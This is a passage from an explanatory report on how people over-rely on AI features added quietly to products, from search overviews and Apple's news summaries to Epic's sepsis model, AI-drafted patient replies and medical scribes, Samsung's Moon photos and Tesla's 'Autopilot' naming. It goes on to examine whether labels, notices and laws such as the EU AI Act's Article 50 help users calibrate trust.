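Adding reference links raised trust on average, by about the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken, irrelevant or invented. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. It was significant for three of the nine subjects, including inflation and whether AI will replace jobs, but not for vaccines or healthcare.

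Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that citations raised trust in a commercial chatbot's answers, even when the citations were random. Each answer came with no citations, one or five. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Seeing a bad source may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to look.

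Citations therefore reassure many people who never open them, since Pew found that people click a cited source on about 1% of visits. This can do harm because the cited page often doesn't support the sentence, according to tests by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery and by Oumi.

Li and Aral also showed people identical text either as an AI answer or as an ordinary search result, and told them which it was. On average, people trusted it less as an AI answer, but this effect did not hold up in one of the researchers' statistical checks, and by subject it was significant only for inflation. The effect on willingness to share the answer was more robust. If people do discount text they know to be machine-written, those who don't notice the words "AI Overview" may trust it as much as ordinary results.

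The participants only rated answers, and the answers were not deliberately made wrong. The experiment therefore shows that trust can rise for a bad reason, but not that anyone acted on a false claim as a result.

### Summaries that change opinions

AI overviews also appear on subjects where people disagree. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms.

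People's attitudes shifted modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, in whichever direction the summary leaned. Their stated intentions and support for policies shifted less, and summaries that emphasised benefits had no significant effect on either when tested separately. These summaries had more influence on the attitudes of people who trusted AI more.

The researchers also randomly placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. Moving it to the middle slightly weakened its effect on attitudes but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where position was not random, overviews lower on the page had no effect on clicks. Placement at the top therefore seems to matter a good deal for what people click, but only a little for what they think after reading the summary.

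Someone who knows little about a subject and reads an argument about its harms has some reason to worry more, so a change of opinion isn't by itself over-reliance. The researchers made the summaries one-sided, so the experiment doesn't establish how often Google's are. But a reader who mistook a one-sided summary for a fair account of the evidence would be trusting it too much, even if every sentence in it was true.

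### Apple's notification summaries

A search page shows other sources next to the AI answer. In a case reported in the Miami Herald, a user named Punwasi saw an AI overview about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and found a newspaper article directly below that contradicted it. Apple's notification summaries appeared on locked phone screens with no other sources beside them.

Apple introduced notification summaries in late 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. When several alerts from one app pile up, the phone condenses them into a line or two and shows the result under the app's name and icon. A small symbol was the only sign that AI had rewritten the text.

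In December 2024, an Apple AI summary of BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. A few weeks earlier, a summary of New York Times alerts had wrongly described Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January 2025, another summary of BBC alerts listed Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature.

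Apple first promised an update that would make clearer when a notification was a summary. Later in January it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining ones in italics. The same software release switched Apple Intelligence on by default on phones that could run it. News summaries returned in September 2025 as an option, with a warning that summarising may change the meaning of a headline.

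Readers were mainly trusting the news organisations here. For years, they had been right to assume that the words under the BBC's name came from the BBC. That stopped being true when Apple's software began to rewrite the words on the phone. Readers who didn't know about the new function had no reason to change their assumption, so even those with a low opinion of Apple's AI could have believed the headline.

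No one knows how many people believed the false headlines, and anyone who tapped the notification would have seen the real story within seconds. The case is good evidence that a quietly added feature can put false statements under a trusted name, but weak evidence about how people respond. The BBC, which noticed the errors, could compare its own alerts with the summaries and had a reputation to protect, whereas most readers saw only the summary.

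### Assistants in email and office software

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that plants known errors in the output of AI assistants built into email, document and meeting software and records which ones people catch. Figures on time saved or messages drafted don't show whether people catch errors, because a worker can save time and draft messages while accepting every mistake.

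The nearest equivalent is *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), which had people answer questions about videos with or without an AI assistant. In the last of three rounds, the researchers silently replaced one group's reliable assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% for answers from people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. These answers made up 45% of the total for short videos and 60% for long ones. People who had watched it did only slightly worse than people with no assistant.

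The experiment's switch from helpful to deceptive answers is an extreme version of an update that invalidates what users have learned. A real assistant doesn't change like that overnight, and participants have less to lose than an employee who sends a wrong figure to a client. Otherwise, the task is close to asking an assistant what a long meeting decided when a recording is available to check.

Office summaries are harder to check than search answers. A person can check a search answer by looking up one fact, but to find out whether a summary of 40 emails has left out the important one, they have to read most of the emails, which takes nearly all the time the summary was meant to save. People may therefore either check almost nothing or stop using the feature. A study that recorded only how often they used it would miss the errors of the first group and the disuse of the second.

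## Medical records, cameras and household appliances

An AI summary of a week in hospital is at least as hard to check as a summary of 40 emails, and doctors who never met the patient may later read it as an account of what happened. People use charts, photographs and scans as records of things they can no longer see for themselves. When a company adds an AI feature to a product that makes these records, the feature's guesses appear among the observations and look just like them.

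### A sepsis warning inside the hospital record

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that runs inside the record and scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the one with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At standard alert thresholds, the model caught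 33% of cases and 12% of its alerts were right, according to a summary of earlier research in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). Those rates imply an alert in nearly a fifth of hospitalisations.

Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. The Michigan researchers ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, because the model used antibiotics as an input and a score could rise after a doctor had begun treating an infection. Epic had also defined sepsis by billing codes. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed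 the study.

Epic's 2022 revision of its sepsis model is clearly better than the old version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

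All four health systems replaced the old version of the model with the new one and changed nothing else about how staff worked. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases with the new version, while Emory, in Georgia, needed 37. What a doctor learns about the scores in one hospital may therefore be wrong in another. The published results also don't show how many cases the old version caught and the new one missed, which Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score would measure.

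Most of these figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff see alerts one at a time. Staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions.

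Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the model's ranking accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered. Their figures come from one health system that hadn't tuned the model to its own patients, so others may do better. Still, it would be unwise to silence alerts without testing whether important ones are lost.

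With so many false alerts, ignoring them seems a bigger danger than obeying them blindly. Staff are more likely to rely too heavily on the model when it gives no alert and they take that as reassurance. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. Among those the new version did not flag, about 2% did, so patients without an alert had roughly half the average risk. Another group, 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, fell ill in the first hour without a blood count, before the model could score them reliably.

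These studies measured the model's accuracy, not whether staff checked patients less because of it. They also can't show why hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. Hospitals may do this because they trust the company that already runs their records, or because a model that comes with the records system is easy to switch on.

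### Planted errors in replies to patients

Record systems now also draft replies to messages patients send their doctors. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested whether doctors catch mistakes in such drafts, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit.

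Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors reviewing AI-generated drafts missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

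This is some of the most direct evidence of over-reliance on this kind of feature. The researchers knew where the errors were, the doctors' task was to review and edit the drafts, and at least two of the errors could have been fatal. But every doctor saw the drafts, so we can't tell how often they would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. The patients were also fictitious, which may have made the doctors less careful. And because nearly everyone trusted the drafts, the results provide little evidence on whether the more trusting doctors missed more errors.

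### Which drafts clinicians use

Doctors and nurses ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used the drafts about 20% of the time in a study of more than 55,000 messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found usage rates from 12% to about 36% in studies of live record systems. One reason may be that poor drafts save no time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, based on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors.

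Clinicians seem to choose the better drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's record system. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded.

Incomplete answers, the wrong patient's data and the wrong name in the greeting were less common in the drafts that clinicians used. A few subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common. Clinicians may be better at rejecting drafts that look wrong than at noticing what a plausible draft leaves out.

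That explanation fits the planted-error experiment, where two of the four errors were missed emergencies. The evidence from Stanford is thin, though. The drafts that were used contained only 36 errors, so the increases are based on very few cases, and the checker's labels exactly matched a doctor's on only half of the messages they both reviewed.

When doctors edit an AI draft, the result may also differ from the reply they would have written themselves. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a test with 100 simulated messages from cancer patients. Replies that doctors wrote with the help of a draft differed significantly in content from those they wrote without one, and 7.7% of the drafts would have been unsafe to send unedited.

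### Notes that become the record

An error in a medical note can influence every later decision about a patient, not just a single exchange as an error in a reply would, because the next doctor has little reason to doubt the note.

AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the note for the clinician to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They used AI models to find possible errors in the 565 notes and then to try to refute each error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products wrote up telephone consultations as if they had included a physical examination. In one of these calls, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

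The researchers had no access to the products' connections with patient records, which might have prevented some mistakes. Excluding names and dates that the products invented but a record would have supplied, the error rate was 24.8%. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers told the reviewing model to be lenient rather than strict, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The rate of one note in three is therefore less certain than it sounds, but an invented examination is an error by any standard. The study shows which errors clinicians would need to catch but did not measure how many of them clinicians catch.

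In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten junior doctors at NYU Langone Health edited two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a doctor and the other by an AI tool inside Epic's electronic health record. They had ten minutes to read the record and three to edit each summary. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

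Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and rated those that began as AI drafts more complete, but slightly worse for invented or wrong statements. The doctor's version was better on errors in 26% of comparisons, the AI version in 9.5%, and the rest were ties. The senior doctors rated only edited summaries, so the AI drafts may simply have had more errors to start with.

The editors weren't told which summaries came from the AI. Unless they guessed, trust in AI or in Epic can't explain why they changed less of the AI's text. Small, the lead author, has since warned that the tool can lead clinicians to believe its text is correct (Becker's Hospital Review, *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*). The tool now links its statements to the original notes, which should make errors quicker to find.

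In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, several doctors admitted trusting the AI scribe too much, and one assumed it was accurate even in languages the doctor couldn't speak. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 regular users of generative AI at a Romanian hospital, who said they checked line by line about 70% of the documents it produced. Those who trusted it more checked less. Most used ChatGPT, so the survey is evidence about trust in AI rather than in a familiar record system.

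### Detail that the camera did not record

A phone camera can improve a photograph of the Moon in two ways. It can take several pictures and average them. Because the noise varies randomly from picture to picture while the Moon stays the same, averaging 16 pictures cuts the noise to about a quarter and reveals detail that the sensor recorded. The camera can also use a model trained on sharp pictures to fill in detail that probably belongs there. This method suits the Moon because it always shows nearly the same face to Earth.

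In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos accused Samsung of faking its phones' Moon pictures. The user blurred an image of the Moon, displayed it on a screen and photographed it with a Galaxy phone. The photograph showed detail missing from the blurred image. Tom's Guide's *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations* covers the dispute.

Samsung denied pasting in a stored picture. "It does not apply any image overlaying to the photo," it said in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023). Samsung said the phone recognises the Moon, combines several frames and then applies a deep-learning "detail enhancement engine". BGR's *Samsung Attempts To Explain Its Fake Moon Photos* concludes that this last step probably produced the extra detail.

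Both sides can be right, because a model can add craters without copying them from a stored photograph. Samsung also said it would reduce confusion between the real Moon and pictures of it, which Laptop Mag's *Samsung refutes 'fake' Moon shot claims* took to mean that the test was invalid. But photographing a blurred picture was a good test, because with the real Moon nobody can easily tell whether the phone recovered a crater or added it.

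Samsung also introduced the function quietly, through an existing setting. Scene Optimiser, which adjusts pictures to suit their subject, had been available since the Galaxy S10 and began to recognise the Moon with the S21. Owners can turn it off, but only if they know what it does. The dispute doesn't show how many owners believed the camera had recorded the detail, or that anyone was harmed as a result. An invented detail would matter much more in a photograph of a car's number plate or a skin lesion.

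### The scanner that changed numbers

A machine can alter what it records without using machine learning. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine. The plan listed three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan showed 14.13 for all three.

The cause was the compression method, which saved space by storing one of several similar small patches of the page and using it in place of the others. If the software treated a 6 and an 8 as the same shape, it could print one where the other belonged. Xerox first linked the problem to a lower-quality setting, whose menu included a warning that characters might change. Kriesel then showed that the problem could also occur at the factory settings, and Xerox issued a software fix.

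People expect a bad scan to be blurred, so a blurred digit gives them a reason to check the original. The wrong digits in the Xerox scans were sharp. Moon pictures and AI-written notes have the same problem, because the software removes the visible flaws that used to show people where to be careful. Xerox could fix its fault by stopping the substitution, but a learned feature has no single rule that its makers can remove.

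### Thermostats, alarms and other appliances

Evidence from the home is much weaker. Many surveys measure whether people would buy or accept smart appliances, including whether an AI label makes them keener. These surveys can't show whether owners stop checking the dinner in an oven that recognises food, or the floor after a robot vacuum has cleaned it.

In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that learns a heating schedule from its owners' behavior. The interviewees generally liked it but found its learning less useful than they had expected and had trouble understanding how it worked. Some invented ways around its mistakes. These owners had poor mental models of the thermostat, but they were not complacent, because they noticed its errors and corrected them.

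Errors in safety devices are harder to notice. In 2014 Nest found that its smoke alarm, which people could silence by waving at it, might mistake other movements for a wave and delay a warning. Owners had no practical way to discover this fault before a fire. Nest switched the function off remotely, and the recall covered about 440,000 alarms. The recall is evidence that the design was dangerous, but it doesn't show that owners relied on the alarm too much.

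In *Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry-Based Home Baby Monitors* (2018), Bonafide and colleagues tested two consumer monitors on infants in hospital. One detected low oxygen inconsistently and the other never detected it. A reassuring display could therefore be wrong, but the researchers didn't study whether parents checked their babies less. Trials of hearing aids that use learned noise reduction likewise tend to measure how well people understand speech or which setting they prefer. A wearer who likes the quieter sound may not know that the device has also removed a voice or a warning.

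### Who sees the error, and who pays for it

These products differ in how visible their errors are, how soon anyone can discover them and who suffers the consequences.

| Error | Can the user see it? | How soon? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for a patient with sepsis | Only by examining the patient | Often within hours | The patient |
| Drafted reply that omits a warning | Yes, by reading the patient's message closely | Before sending, or perhaps never | The patient |
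| Invented finding in a medical note | The clinician who was there can; a later reader usually can't | While the clinician remembers the visit | The patient |
| Detail added to a Moon photograph | Rarely | Perhaps never | Usually nobody |
| Changed digit in a scan | Only beside the original | Possibly after someone has thrown the original away | Whoever relies on the number |
| Bad heating schedule | Yes, the room is too cold or too warm | Within hours | The household |
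| Smoke alarm that silences itself | No | During a fire | The household |

With medical records, the doctor decides whether to spend time checking a drafted reply, but the patient bears most of the harm if it is unsafe. Suppose that 7.7% of drafts are unsafe, as in the cancer test, and that a two-minute check would catch the problem. By the earlier rule, checking is worthwhile if an unsafe reply does more harm than losing 26 minutes, which it plainly can. Conscience, professional rules and the threat of a lawsuit give doctors their own reasons to check, but a full inbox discourages it.

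Doctors also get less feedback than the owner of a badly set thermostat. A patient falsely reassured by an AI-drafted reply may go to a different hospital, and the doctor who sent the reply may never find out, so that doctor could sincerely report years of good experience with the drafts.

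## What names, notices and labels change, and what the law requires

Telling people about a new function is the easiest remedy for a quiet addition, and lawmakers often try it first. How much it helps depends on what people are told. A company can tell users that a function runs on AI, that the product has changed, what the function does badly, or how likely a given output is to be correct. Only the last two help users judge when to check the output.

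Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 1 of the 90 easy ones and 5 of the 10 hard ones wrong. Checking an answer takes the user one minute and always catches an error. Each wrong answer the user accepts wastes 10 minutes of their time.

| What the user checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 answers at random | 20 | 48 | 68 |
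| The 10 hard answers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An "AI-generated" label might lead someone who checked nothing to check 20 answers at random. That person trusts the assistant less than before but is slightly worse off, because most of the checked answers were already right. Random checks would save time overall only if each error wasted more than about 17 minutes. A note saying which questions the assistant is more likely to get wrong would cut the total time lost by two-thirds. A survey of how much people trust the assistant couldn't distinguish the label's effect from the note's.

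People who are told only that a product has changed have a reason to recheck it but don't know what to check. If Bansal and colleagues' imaginary doctor had heard that her software had a new version, she would have known that her experience with it was out of date, but she would still have had to discover that the software now failed on elderly patients.

### What the word "AI" does

In *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)"*, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed American adults descriptions of products and services that were identical except that some included the words "artificial intelligence". People who saw those words, for example in the description of a smart television, were less willing to buy. The researchers attributed this to lower emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable people feel about depending on something. The effect was stronger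 for riskier purchases.

That gives companies a reason to keep quiet about AI, but it reveals little about over-reliance. The descriptions didn't indicate how well either version worked, so we can't tell which group's trust better matched the product's performance. Also, someone whose television gains an AI function through an update has already bought the television.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how trust changes when people or organisations admit to using AI in their work. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he or she used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20% when they learned that the designer used AI. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

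This puts an honest company in an awkward position. If disclosing a change lowers trust by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 30, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below two in three. The chance could easily be that low for a quiet change on a company's own servers. A legal duty to disclose changes the calculation because competitors then have to disclose too.

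The effect of AI labels was less certain in Li and Aral's search experiment, and labels on a flattering chatbot did little to reduce its influence. None of these experiments shows that people got better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

### Names that suggest too much

A name can create a specific false belief, which is easier to judge than a general change in trust. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five partial automation systems, giving the systems' names but not the carmakers'. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name.

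Autopilot required hands on the wheel, so those 48% were wrong. The names also misled people in the other direction. Most thought it would be unsafe to drive hands-free with Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for it. Some respondents would have known "Autopilot" from news about Tesla, so leaving out the carmaker's name didn't fully remove the brand's influence.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided that problem with invented names in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). It described the same system to people either as "AutonoDrive", stressing what it could do, or as "DriveAssist", stressing its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the system to handle situations it couldn't. The name and the description changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The gap between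 Cadillac, Tesla and Nissan owners in the institute's later survey is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Telling people what a function cannot do

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied how long the effects of a first description last. In their study, 51 people each drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control three times over six weeks. Beforehand, one group read an accurate description of the system, another read one that left out its problems, and a third read about problems that never occurred.

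With experience, all three groups' mental models became more accurate. Trust rose steadily among people who had read about the real problems, and fell without recovering among those who had not. An honest description can therefore make trust more stable as well as more accurate.

The invented problems faded from people's mental models when people never encountered them. It is good for a false warning to fade, but a driver can't tell it from a true warning about a rare problem. Someone who reads that the car may miss a stationary vehicle may also forget that warning after driving for two years without encountering the failure. A single notice at purchase or on the day of an update is therefore poorly suited to warning drivers about the rarest and most dangerous limits.

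*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 418 British adults rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each screen showed the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced it. The researchers gave five groups different introductions. One group saw no examples, one saw confident predictions, one saw unsure predictions, and one saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's verdict on the same lesion.

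That demonstration of limits made a detectable difference mainly in comparison with the group that saw no examples. The difference appeared when people rated individual predictions, but not reliably when they filled in a questionnaire about the AI as a whole. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which isn't very surprising, since participants couldn't learn which predictions were right.

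Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about a third of the variation in how well calibrated the case-by-case ratings were, and the introduction for about 3%. But some of that third probably comes from how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance, partly on that person's own set of cases. Even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70%, the distances would have differed between sets because the AI did better on some than on others. In the raw ratings, the set accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation and the introduction for about 5%.

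Participants also only rated the predictions and never had to accept or reject one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that information about limits improves calibration, and it didn't test whether that information improves reliance.

### Labels for whole products

Some researchers propose a simple rating for AI products, like the letter grades on food packaging in some European countries. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) tested data security and privacy labels on 102 people, using imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Participants trusted products with higher ratings more, and they trusted unlabeled products about as much as those with the middle rating.

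*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), a follow-up with 100 people, used a traffic light to show overall trustworthiness. Better ratings increased people's trust, acceptance and intention to use the product. They didn't change how people rated the brand, although the brands were invented and people saw each logo only briefly. Good and bad ratings both seemed to have a stronger influence on people who knew more about AI, so labels might be least helpful to those who know the least about it.

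Pfeuffer treats the middling trust in unlabelled products as a bias, but it could equally be a sensible guess by someone with no information. Because the products didn't exist and the researcher assigned the ratings at random, no level of trust could be right or wrong. The labels clearly changed average trust, but the experiments couldn't test whether they helped people rely on products more appropriately.

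A real label would also describe the whole product, so the owner couldn't learn from it which function to check, and the next update could make it out of date.

### When saying nothing may be better

Every notice takes some attention, and a few functions may not warrant one. People can also misuse a safety function because they know about it. In a trial of anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis, Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that cabs with the brakes had about as many crashes as cabs without them, and observers judged that drivers with the brakes took more risks. Telling drivers that a car can brake for itself might similarly reduce the benefit, because drivers who don't know about automatic emergency braking can't deliberately follow more closely in reliance on it.

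Frequent notices also lose their effect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) warn companies about "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see all the time. Someone who sees the same AI notice on every email summary will probably ignore it even when a summary leaves out a deadline.

The argument for silence fails when the function requires people to act differently. For example, many drivers had learned to pump the brake pedal on slippery roads, but anti-lock brakes worked best if they pressed it hard and held it. Pilots also had to recognise a false activation of Boeing's MCAS software and disable it.

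It also fails when people already depend on something that the function changes. Spam filtering is a poor candidate for silence because even people who have never heard of the filter rely on their inbox. A person waiting for a job offer takes an empty inbox to mean that no offer has come, and only someone who knows about the junk folder will look there. Apple's summaries had the same effect on readers who relied on the BBC's name.

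People may also discover an unannounced function when they notice it working. A driver whose car brakes in time to prevent a crash learns that it has emergency braking and that it worked. Kim's results suggest that this adds confidence but not understanding. A sensible compromise would be to say nothing at first, then explain what the system can miss after it first acts, once the driver has parked.

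It is still reasonable not to tell users about a model that guesses which app a phone should load next. If it guesses wrong, the app opens a moment later, and the user has nothing to check.

### California's case against Tesla's names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can threaten a company's sales over a misleading name. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV announced that Tesla had broken state law by advertising driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's marketing had also described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The administrative judge found that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading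 Autopilot marketing* (2026).

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) says Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February and would keep both licences.

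Tesla is still contesting the ruling. In a complaint dated 13 February, it said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). No court appears to have decided the case by early December 2026. Teoh's survey suggests that the name "Autopilot" misled many people, although the respondents were drivers in general, not Tesla's customers.

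The DMV's decision was about marketing. Inside the car, however, an update in early 2026 renamed the menu's "Autopilot" section "Self-Driving" without changing what the car did, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). An owner who installed the update now sees a bolder name than before but still has to supervise the car.

Tesla adopted a more modest name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", in China and Europe. Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* (2026) reports that the change in China came in May. Tesla's European websites followed around the start of October, which Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) links to the company's efforts to win approval in Europe. Dutch regulators, who approved a more restricted version of the system in April, said that a car with it "is not self-driving".

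The ruling covers what a company tells buyers, so it does little for someone who already owns the car. Since 2023, a separate California law, SB 1398, has required a carmaker or dealer that adds a partial automation feature through an update to give the owner a distinct notice that names the feature and describes its functions and limitations. Few laws come closer to requiring companies to state a feature's limits when they add it. But the law may not cover an update that changes how an existing feature behaves, because it refers to updates that add a feature.

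Buyers who want compensation may also have to sue individually. In October 2026 a federal appeals court stopped California customers from suing Tesla as a group over its claim that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). Such a case might be even harder for someone who receives a function by update, because no advertisement for that function could have influenced the original purchase.

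### Rules for cars in Europe and China

Many countries, including EU members but not the United States, apply vehicle rules under a United Nations agreement. One of these rules, UN Regulation 171, covers partial driving automation and has been in force since September 2024. It bars carmakers from describing a system in a way that misleads customers about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. The system must also monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if they are not.

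UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates, including those that add functions after sale. Before an update runs, the carmaker must tell the owner its purpose and how it will change the vehicle's functions. If the update affects a system that the authorities have approved, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval.

These duties to announce a change may not produce useful announcements. Tesla's May 2026 release notes named no situation that the new version handled worse, but notes like these might well satisfy the duty to describe changes.

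China tightened its rules in 2025. In February, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and remote updates for connected cars. The notice required carmakers to file updates with the authorities. In April, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do. According to Reuters, the ministry also told them to stop using unapproved updates to customers' cars to test and improve these systems.

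The Chinese approach clearly covers functions added after sale, and relies less on owners reading anything. An official who reviews an update can ask for test results that owners would never see. The disadvantage is that review delays updates, which matters when an update fixes a dangerous fault. Owners also can't learn from an approval which of their habits are out of date.

### The EU's duty to disclose AI

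For chatbots, search engines and office software, the main European rule is Article 50 of the AI Act. Its first duty requires companies that provide interactive AI to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first use it. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the purposes of this duty include helping people "to avoid overreliance" and to calibrate their trust. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers systems already on the market by then, and breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL's *AI Act update*).

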